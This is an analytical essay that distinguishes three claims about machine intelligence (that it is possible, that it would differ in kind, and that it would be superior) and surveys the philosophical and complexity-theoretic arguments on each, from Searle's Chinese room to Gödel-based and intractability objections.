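# Three separate claims about machine intelligence: that it is possible, that it would differ in kind, and that it would be superior in degree

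## The three claims and how they relate

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers built machines that did one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising images. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as a human. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about three separate claims: that such a machine is possible, that its mind would differ in kind from a human mind, and that it would be more intelligent than its builders.

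The possibility claim is that a machine can have general intelligence at about the human level. The difference claim is that machine minds would differ in kind from the thinking of humans and other animals, whether or not they were better. The superiority claim is that machine minds would exceed human intelligence on some stated measure.

People often confuse these three claims. If someone says that a computer might one day reason as well as a person, one listener may object that it would have no feelings, and another may worry that it would outwit everybody. The first reply is about difference in kind and the second is about superiority, so neither addresses whether such a machine is possible.

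The claims also differ in logical form. A single intelligent machine, at any time or place, would prove the possibility claim. The difference and superiority claims are generalisations about machine minds, and people rarely state how broadly they mean them. If the claim is that every possible machine mind would differ from ours, one counterexample refutes it. The claim that most of the machine minds people are likely to build would differ from ours can be true despite many exceptions, but supporting it requires evidence about what engineers actually build.

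A philosophy blog post, *the singularity overview and framework* (2012), divides the debate about the technological singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) differently, into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. It acknowledges that breaking a topic into theses can hide the connections between them. That worry applies here too, because the three claims connect in places, mostly where someone defines a word in a way that builds one claim into another.

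### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

The term "strong AI" is especially confusing because it has two meanings. In popular use, it is another name for AGI. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", so that a computer running the right program literally understands things. He contrasted this with weak AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, to which he had no objection.

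His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say he did not eat the hamburger, though the story leaves that out. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program understood the story.

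Searle answered with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand back in response to others, and he identifies them only by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions, or that he is giving them answers. With practice he gets so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that since the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

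Searle stipulated that the room answers as well as a native speaker does, so its performance is not in dispute. He argued that two systems could both pass the Turing test (which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's) while only one of them understood anything. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, along with the rulebook and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. Philosophers disagree about who wins this exchange.

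Searle also accepted that machines can think. He wrote that humans are thinking machines, and that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. He allowed that some quite different chemistry might also produce thought, and compared this to the empirical question of whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. He denied only that anything could think solely because it ran the right program. A reader who takes "strong AI is impossible" to mean "no machine will ever match human abilities" therefore misreads him in two ways, because he was not writing about abilities and did not rule out thinking machines. His position is a version of the difference claim. In his view, a computer might give the same answers as a Chinese speaker and still differ from her in kind, because nothing in it understands.

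Strong AI in Searle's sense could also be true without any machine having general intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs", a remark that Searle thought fatal to strong AI. If McCarthy was right, thermostats already have very simple minds, though they are nowhere near having general intelligence.

The meanings of "weak AI" and "strong AI" kept shifting after 1980. Morgan (2018), in *Yesterday's tomorrow today*, traces how "weak AI" came to refer to a machine's functions and "strong AI" to the kind of entity it is. Other writers use "weak AI" for systems with a narrow range, which can include a chess program that beats every living player. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, define it this way and add that such systems often exceed human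 performance in their own domains.

"AGI" has a different problem, because authors use the term for different levels of ability, some of them above the human level. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the shared term gives a false impression of agreement. They list eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the ability to learn any task with training, and success on data not seen in training. They also quote the definition OpenAI adopted in 2018, which says AGI would "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who accepts that definition and argues that AGI is possible is also arguing for a superiority claim, perhaps without noticing.

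In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further and denies that humans meet the standard. He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and humans cannot. He borrows one example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a fixed but random order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun doubts that the brain could ever learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. Another example comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. People asked to find the longest route through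 a set of points, instead of the shortest, do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

Yampolskiy is right that human intelligence is specialised, which is why the possibility claim includes the words "at about the human level". A machine can satisfy that claim while failing at many tasks, so long as people fail at many too. But he then defines AGI as the ability to learn everything learnable, and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing and that the debate over how quickly one would follow the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". A definition cannot settle that debate, because the time engineers take to get from a human-level machine to a much better one depends on the engineering, whichever machine is called "AGI".

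"Superintelligence" has the clearest standard definition of the three terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest humans in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in the online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group*, describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions concern performance, and Bostrom explicitly left open how a superintelligence would be built and whether it would be conscious. A superintelligence is therefore superior in degree by definition, but it may or may not differ in kind.

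In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that, as the philosopher David Chalmers quotes him in *The Singularity*, can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. This is purely a claim of superiority, with a very wide scope. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane define ultraintelligence as surpassing human intelligence both qualitatively and quantitatively, and as including the ability to improve its own architecture. Their definition combines superiority, possibly difference, and a specific engineering skill, and an argument for any one of these would leave the others unsupported. They also complain that the literature uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

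### Conditional claims and four strengths

The difference and superiority claims are usually conditional: if a general machine existed, it would think in an alien way and would soon be cleverer than we are. A person can accept both claims and still doubt the possibility claim, just as a zoologist can say what a living mammoth would eat while doubting that anybody will ever breed one.

Chalmers's argument for a singularity illustrates this structure with three premises: there will be AI, meaning roughly human-level AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is far more intelligent again. The last two premises are conditionals about superiority, so a critic who rejects the first can accept both without being committed to any prediction about the future. Bostrom held a view with this structure in *Superintelligence*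 (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He was unsure when human-level AI would arrive, but thought the further step to superintelligence would probably be quicker.

The mistake also happens in reverse. A good reason to doubt that a general machine can exist is not a reason to doubt claims about what such a machine would be like. The conditionals are also only as clear as their terms. According to a sceptical account published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++ in one of his talks. The complaint has some force. If "AI" means a machine as able as an average person, the first part of the improvement to AI+ falls within the existing human range, so the step looks modest. If it means a machine as able as the best human in every field, there is no human example of greater ability.

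Each claim can also be made in four strengths, since a person may mean that something is possible in principle, feasible with resources people could actually muster, likely, or already true. Ordinary phrasing blurs these distinctions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* covers most of the range in a single phrase when it describes the claims of artificial intelligence as claims that computers "do or at least can (or someday might) think".

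Whole brain emulation illustrates the difference between being possible in principle and being feasible. It would involve scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer, so that the model does whatever that brain would have done. Emulation is possible in principle if a computer can reproduce everything in the brain that matters to its performance, which is itself disputed. Whether it is feasible depends on how much detail the model needs. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a technical roadmap for the project, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the same series of guides to Bostrom's book, describes the disagreement about detail. The connections between neurons plus simple neuron models might be enough, or the model might have to track the states of membranes and the concentrations of chemicals. The physicist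 Richard Jones argues that it would have to go down to molecules, and that the project is therefore infeasible. Even if he is right about feasibility, emulation would remain possible in principle.

Showing that machine intelligence is likely, and not only possible, requires further premises about time, money and motive. In *The singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers (2012) says his original article made two points: that people should take the possibility of a singularity seriously, and that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific obstacles prevent them. Prinz (2013), a philosopher who responded to him, describes this outcome as likely but not quite inevitable, since natural disasters or a lack of motivation could prevent it.

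"Already true" is the strongest of the four, and it rests on a different type of evidence, namely tests on existing machines. Such tests showed decades ago that machines are superior at chess. Whether "already true" holds for general intelligence depends on where one sets the threshold.

### Three senses of difference

"Differ in kind" can mean at least three things. A machine may have an unusual ability profile, which is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks, including the kinds of error it makes. It may have different inner workings and so reach its answers by a different method. Or it may have a different conceptual reach, which is the set of ideas it can come to understand, given time and aids such as pencil and paper.

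Two systems can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others. The Chinese room and a native speaker have the same ability profile, at least for written Chinese, but completely different inner workings. Two people with much the same kind of brain can have very different ability profiles; Yampolskiy points out that only a tiny fraction of humanity can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics. And a gap in ability may not reflect a difference in reach. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, because human working memory is too small, but anyone who has learned multiplication understands the task and can do it on paper.

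Still, there are some logical links. If one mind can grasp an idea that another never could, their abilities differ on at least one task, so a difference in reach guarantees a difference in profile, but not vice versa. Similarly, two systems with exactly the same workings, history and time to think would perform identically, so a difference in profile shows that at least one of these differs, but not which.

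Some writers define intelligence in a way that rules out the difference claim. Morgan quotes a 2016 report in which a Stanford panel of AI experts holds that a calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. On that view, intelligence is a single spectrum that includes every machine and every person. Morgan objects that a spectrum has no thresholds, so only distance along it separates a human from a calculator. His objection seems right as far as inner workings go, because the panel defined intelligence by how well a thing functions in its environment, and such a definition cannot capture differences in how the thing does so.

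Whether a machine differs in kind also depends on what it is compared with. Natural cognition includes dolphins, elephants and mice, and Yampolskiy notes that each of these species is competent at a range of tasks that only partly overlaps with ours. A machine could therefore differ from humans without differing from every animal. Conceptual reach is the hardest of the three senses to gather evidence on, because people cannot list the ideas they are unable to have.

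### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The superiority claim needs a measure, and Bostrom's 2014 book offers three broad ways in which a mind could be better than ours. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the short definition in the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry. The forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry describes a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the reading group, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

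Speed is the simplest case, and a fast brain emulation is the standard example. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's illustration of an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it would watch the cup fall towards the carpet for hours. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through a subjective year of about 8,766 hours in about 8 hours and 46 minutes.

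Speed bears only on the superiority claim. A fast emulation has the same inner workings as the person it copies, makes the same mistakes, and can grasp the same ideas. Speeding up a human-speed emulation is mostly a matter of hardware. *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, implies that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power and about the same memory. A thousandfold speed-up would then take roughly a thousand times the computing power. This is one of the few places where the possibility claim comes close to establishing the superiority claim, because once an emulation exists, computers that can run it faster than human speed are enough to make it superior in speed.

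Wilks (2019) argued in a Gresham College lecture on AI that it is hard to connect speed as such with any advance in intelligence, because recognising patterns depends on a large memory with good indexing and retrieval, and engineers can always raise raw speed by adding parallel hardware. Whether speed counts depends largely on how intelligence is measured. The fast emulation would get exactly the same score as its original on a test with unlimited time, but a one-hour test would give it the equivalent of six weeks to work.

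The collective form also belongs to the superiority claim. Its members could be ordinary human minds, or copies of one. It works best on jobs that split into parts. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find one fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would do only a bit better than one. Existing organisations do not qualify. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community in 1997, arguing that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

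Quality superintelligence is the form that involves the claim of difference in kind. It can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, and Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. Such a mind is superior to ours, and it must also have a different set of abilities, since it can do tasks that we cannot. Whether it also has a wider conceptual reach depends on why humans fail at those tasks. If they fail only because life is too short, a human who thought fast enough would succeed, and the superintelligence's advantage would be only speed.

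Bostrom distinguished what each of the three forms does well directly from what it could do indirectly, by first building one of the other forms, and he thought their indirect reach was the same. But this is a prediction about what a fast mind or a large group would manage to build, so the existence of a fast human-like mind doesn't imply the existence of a deeper one unless there is some further reason to think the fast mind would succeed in building it.

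### The eight combinations

A reader can accept or reject each of the three claims, which gives eight possible positions. The table pairs each position with a machine that fits it. The first three columns show which claims someone would accept or reject if they expected all machine minds to resemble that machine. In the last four rows the machine is not general, so the verdicts on difference and superiority apply to it as a narrow system.

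| Possibility | Difference | Superiority | A machine that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Accept | A general machine that thinks in an alien way and outperforms people in virtually every field |
| Accept | Accept | Reject | A general but alien mind, better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and no better overall |
| Accept | Reject | Accept | A brain emulation at 1,000 times human speed |
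| Accept | Reject | Reject | A brain emulation at human speed |
| Reject | Accept | Accept | A chess engine, which finds moves in an unhuman way and beats everyone, at chess only |
| Reject | Accept | Reject | A tic-tac-toe program that looks up every move in a complete table and can only draw against a careful adult |
| Reject | Reject | Accept | An emulation of the human visual system alone, which sorts photographs as people do, but much faster |
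| Reject | Reject | Reject | An emulation of a mouse brain at a mouse's speed |

The human-speed emulation is the most useful case in this table because it bears on all three claims. If it is possible, then general machine intelligence is possible, and at least one machine mind would be neither different from ours nor better. That would refute any version of the difference or superiority claim that covers every possible machine. It would not refute versions limited to the machines people are likely to build, because most AI developers are not copying brains.

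Searle and Wilks would each move an emulation to another row. Searle considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and denied that it would understand Chinese. He argued that one could build the same pattern of firings out of water pipes and valves, and that the pipes would understand nothing because they reproduce the form of the brain's activity without its causal powers. For him the emulation differs from us in kind however well it performs, so it belongs with the alien mind in the second row. Someone who thinks only the pattern of activity matters would leave it where it is. Wilks, given his doubts about speed, would move the fast emulation down a row, to join the one at human speed.

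A machine could think very differently from us without being better overall. People forget this possibility more often than the others, but an argument that machines would think differently does not by itself show that they would think better. It would be hard to verify that such a machine was no better overall, because that requires some way of weighing a strength in one task against a weakness in another.

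All eight rows are consistent as they stand, but widening the superiority claim from one domain to all of them creates contradictions. A machine that exceeds humans across virtually all domains can do at least what humans can do across those domains, so it is general. Nobody can consistently hold that such a machine can exist and that a general machine cannot, so on this reading the fifth and seventh rows fail. It is still consistent to say that a general machine would beat us at everything if it existed, but that it cannot exist. "All domains" also needs a small adjustment, because in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, nobody can improve on perfect play. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, therefore requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal.

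A second contradiction is to accept that machines would be superior in quality, having ideas no human could ever grasp, while denying that they would differ from us in any sense. This is contradictory because a wider conceptual reach is one of the senses of difference. Accepting that machines would be superior in speed or numbers does not create the same contradiction.

Definitions can also remove rows from the table. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so under that definition it is contradictory to say that AGI is possible but would not be superior. This rules out both the human-speed emulation and the evenly matched alien. Yampolskiy's definition has the same effect, though neither definition gives any evidence about machines.

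Superiority in one domain does not imply generality, as chess engines show. Systems that are superior in many domains are harder to classify. Yampolskiy suggests that a single agent combining all the narrow systems of 2020 would, on average, outperform any individual person across all possible problems. But those problems include an enormous number that no human has ever cared about, so an agent could have the higher average and still be useless in a kitchen or a courtroom. As the list of domains grows to cover more of what people actually do, a collection of narrow superiorities becomes harder to distinguish from general intelligence. The point at which it qualifies as general depends on how many domains, and which ones, are included in the definition of "general".

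## Arguments that general machine intelligence is possible or impossible in principle

The usual argument that a general machine is possible starts from human beings, the one case of general intelligence that nearly everybody accepts. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from the brain, and the brain is a physical system.
3. A computer can calculate what any physical system does, to whatever accuracy the purpose requires.
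4. Therefore some computer program has general intelligence.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a program has general intelligence if it behaves just as a generally intelligent person would.

Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Yampolskiy denies that human intelligence is general, but this doesn't affect the possibility claim, which requires only intelligence at about the human level. Cartesian dualists believe that a non-physical mind steers the brain, so they deny that the brain alone produces human intelligence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that a computer can reproduce everything mathematicians do. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block deny the unstated assumption. Two more recent groups doubt that anyone could obtain the right program. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*,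 argue that mathematics cannot adequately model the brain. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning human-like cognition from data would take an impossible amount of computing.

### Whether computers can calculate what brains do

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The Church-Turing thesis is that such a machine can compute anything a person could work out by rote with pen and paper. Because this thesis is about people following rules rather than about brains, the argument from the brain needs a stronger version, the physical Church-Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute any function that any physical process computes.

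*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the usual reasons for believing the thesis that a Turing machine can compute the result of any physical process. As far as physicists know, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. In Fox's extreme example, someone encodes a string of symbols in entangled particles, throws them into a black hole, and later decodes the radiation that comes out. If the thesis is true, a Turing machine could compute the result of even this process.

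Nobody has proved either thesis. Turing placed the original one "between a theorem and a definition", and the physical version depends on laws that, as Fox admits, physicists do not fully know. They might discover a process that no Turing machine can imitate, but it would matter to the argument from the brain only if it occurred in brains and affected how people think.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a shorter argument from a theory of thought: thought is some kind of computation, digital computers can perform all possible computations, so digital computers can think. The argument from the brain doesn't need this theory. Someone who denies that thought is computation can still accept that a computer could calculate what a brain does, just as someone who denies that digestion is computation can accept that a computer could calculate what a stomach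 does.

A dualist could accept all this physics and reply that it covers only part of what produces human behaviour. Chalmers considers this the most important remaining objection, because if non-physical processes affect what people do, engineers might be unable to copy them. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for the kind this objection needs, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. Fox repeats Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett's reply that if scientists found that a supposedly non-physical event caused physical events, they would probably decide they had discovered a new sort of physical event.

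### Chalmers's emulation and evolution arguments

Chalmers used the argument from the brain to predict that AI of at least human level will exist within centuries, absent defeaters. He argued that the human brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it within centuries, and that emulating it will produce such AI. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to ban the research.

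He calls the brain a machine because, like every other organ, it appears to consist of parts that behave and interact according to laws. An emulation in his sense needs only enough internal detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of a particular woman, for example, would have to say the kind of thing she would say, but not her exact words on a given occasion.

The premise most open to challenge is that people will be able to emulate a brain before long. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and partly by citing the general progress of science. The first point shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. He has to rely on the trend in science for a date within centuries, and that is much weaker support. A reader who doubts the trend can drop the words "before long" and still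 have an argument that machine intelligence is possible.

His evolutionary argument has two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution did that, people can produce AI before long. The second rests on the idea that evolution has no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do the same much faster.

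This argument does not require brains to be computable. Even if brains depend on a physical process that no computer can imitate, evolution produced them, and perhaps engineers could too. They might have to use living tissue, in which case some people would hesitate to call the result a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires an artificial intelligence to be "made, not grown", and it is unclear whether a laboratory-built brain would meet that requirement.

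An opponent can reply that evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Evolution's success on Earth does not rule this out, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone able to ask the question would live on a planet where it had. This is a serious objection to the claim that machine intelligence will arrive "before long", but a much weaker one to the claim that it is possible in principle, because even an extremely lucky process would have shown that matter can be arranged so that it thinks.

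### Gödel's theorem

The most famous attempt to show that a computer could never match a human mind comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. It is consistent if it never contradicts itself. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For each such system, he showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A system that proved G would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

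Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. A computer running a fixed theorem-proving program can prove only the theorems of some formal system. He claimed that a mathematician who examines that system can see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the computer cannot prove it. Since she can do this for any such program, he concluded, she cannot be running one herself. Penrose later developed the argument and concluded that no computer can emulate human thought.

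The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true if the system is consistent, which the system can prove too. To conclude that G itself is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. She may know this about a simple system, but a program that reproduced everything a mathematician can do would be immensely complicated, and she would have no way to check that it was consistent. Real mathematicians also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so an accurate program of one might be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem would then not apply to it.

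Humans have similar limits. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but nobody concludes that everyone else has a more powerful kind of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if humans had no such limits in mathematics, someone would still need to show that this matters for intelligence more broadly. Proving the Gödel statements of elaborate formal systems is a very small part of what people use their minds for.

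Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown only that an intelligent machine cannot be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that these processes are physical. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses them. He answers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus similarly. Dreyfus argued that human experts rely on intuition, which nobody can write down as rules. But he allowed that the brain might work like a network of many simple units, and engineers can build such networks.

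### Why the Chinese room leaves performance untouched

Searle assumes in his Chinese room argument that a program gives perfect answers, so the argument cannot show that no program could give them. It challenges only the unstated assumption in the argument from the brain, that behaving as an intelligent person would is enough to be intelligent. Block attacked the same assumption.

Chalmers rejects their view because he thinks a system that duplicated a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. But his main argument does not depend on this, because he uses "intelligence" to refer only to behaviour and dispositions to behave. He defines it this way because machines that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

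The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two more arguments of this type. The dualist argument is that thought is conscious experience, which machines cannot have, so machines cannot think. The argument from mind-brain identity theory is that thoughts are specific biological processes, which artificial computers cannot have, so artificial computers cannot think. The encyclopedia objects to the first that nobody seems able to find out whether a computer has experiences, and to the second that tying thought to human biology would also rule out intelligent extraterrestrials. A supporter of either argument could still accept that a computer might one day write a good novel or run a hospital, and deny only that it was thinking while it did so.

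Chalmers's stipulation seems right for the possibility claim, which concerns the ability to do cognitive tasks. Its drawback is that it leaves open whether people would owe anything to a machine that could match human performance, because many traditions base moral and legal standing partly on inner states, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

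Landgrebe and Smith argued in their book *Why machines will never rule the world*, and again in October 2026, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists, so they agree that the brain is physical. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing will reproduce its behaviour.

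Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems, such as brains, from logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. The parts of a complex system depend on one another. The system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and responds to context, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only in part and for limited purposes.

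The formal core of their argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average of one case over a long enough time matches the average across all cases. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Across a large crowd of gamblers, average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one good toss and one bad one turn £100 into £90, so in the long run almost every gambler loses about 5% a round, while a few very lucky ones pull up the average.

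Machine learning theory guarantees good performance only if training examples and later situations come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps shifting and success in training does not guarantee success later.

This step has two problems. First, non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model, since Peters's gamble is non-ergodic and a few lines of arithmetic model it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, their argument depends on complexity, and ergodicity adds little. Second, the lack of a guarantee does not prove failure. People also learn without a guarantee from a past that differs from their future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without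 any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But if the brain is physical, some physical mechanism makes this possible, and they still need to show that no machine could contain a similar one.

People who argue that general machine intelligence is possible often cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it, and that it covers fixed functions, whereas brains and their surroundings keep changing. They are right to distinguish the existence of a network from a way to find it, but the weakest form of the possibility claim requires only that a suitable network exists.

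They give three answers to the argument from physical computability. They argue first that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics offers only very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. Their second answer is that a computer can simulate a brain only if someone supplies the equations and the starting state. For a human brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the environment, which nobody can measure. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process and could not predict an open environment.

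Predicting an open environment is too strict a requirement for machine intelligence. A living person is also a single path through a non-ergodic process and cannot meet that requirement, but still counts as intelligent. An exact simulation of that person, connected to the same world, would cope as well as the person does.

The answer about measurement is stronger, but it mainly affects exact copies of particular brains. A weather model cannot forecast the rain in a given town two months ahead, but it can produce realistic weather. Similarly, a general machine would not have to match any particular person particle for particle. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that language models are working partial models of a complex system, since these models mostly get syntax right. They think partial models can never cover all of human cognition,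 but they do not derive a point at which progress must stop.

Landgrebe and Smith say that their thesis would hold even if a computer could simulate a brain in principle, because they claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. This concession means that they do not dispute that some program would have general intelligence. They argue that nobody will ever obtain such a program, which is a claim about feasibility, although they call it mathematical impossibility.

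Another common objection to their thesis is that AI systems keep getting higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many benchmarks are unreliable, because test questions leak into training data, some tests reject correct answers, and developers optimise for the score. They admit that this does not support their own thesis. A flawed test of an ability is not evidence that the ability is missing, and no set of failed tests could prove their claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They do predict that machines will fail to cope with tests that people keep renewing with material absent from training. Good results on such tests would count against their thesis.

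### Whether learning from human data is intractable

van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, and so that a program for it exists. They deny that anyone could find the program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

In one thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it, both written as strings of ones and zeros. The examples contain no errors, and she can collect as many as she has time for. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The length of her program is limited, but she is guaranteed that a good enough program exists.

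The standard she has to meet is very low. Suppose that 1,000 behaviours are possible in some situation and a human might plausibly choose any of 10. A program that picked at random would be right 1% of the time, and hers only has to beat that by a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but it must stay above 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *n* is the length of the string that describes a situation and *d* is some fixed number. She doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must stay above a bound of the same form. van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

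To show that the task is intractable, they connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples from an unknown source, each a string labeled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

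The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They could test the program it produced on fresh samples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best result. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise one almost certainly doesn't. This procedure would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. On the usual assumption, no such method exists, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

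van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human until somebody tests it rigorously. They also think that building human cognition piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make the pieces and put them together would again solve an intractable problem.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that one such proof replaces the task it describes with a harder one. In the proof, Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour. But the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, the computational problem the proof relies on, can come from any source that a fast program could generate, including sources unlike any human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those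 sources. The proof therefore works only if Dr. Ingenia's method must succeed on every such source, which is far harder than learning human behaviour.

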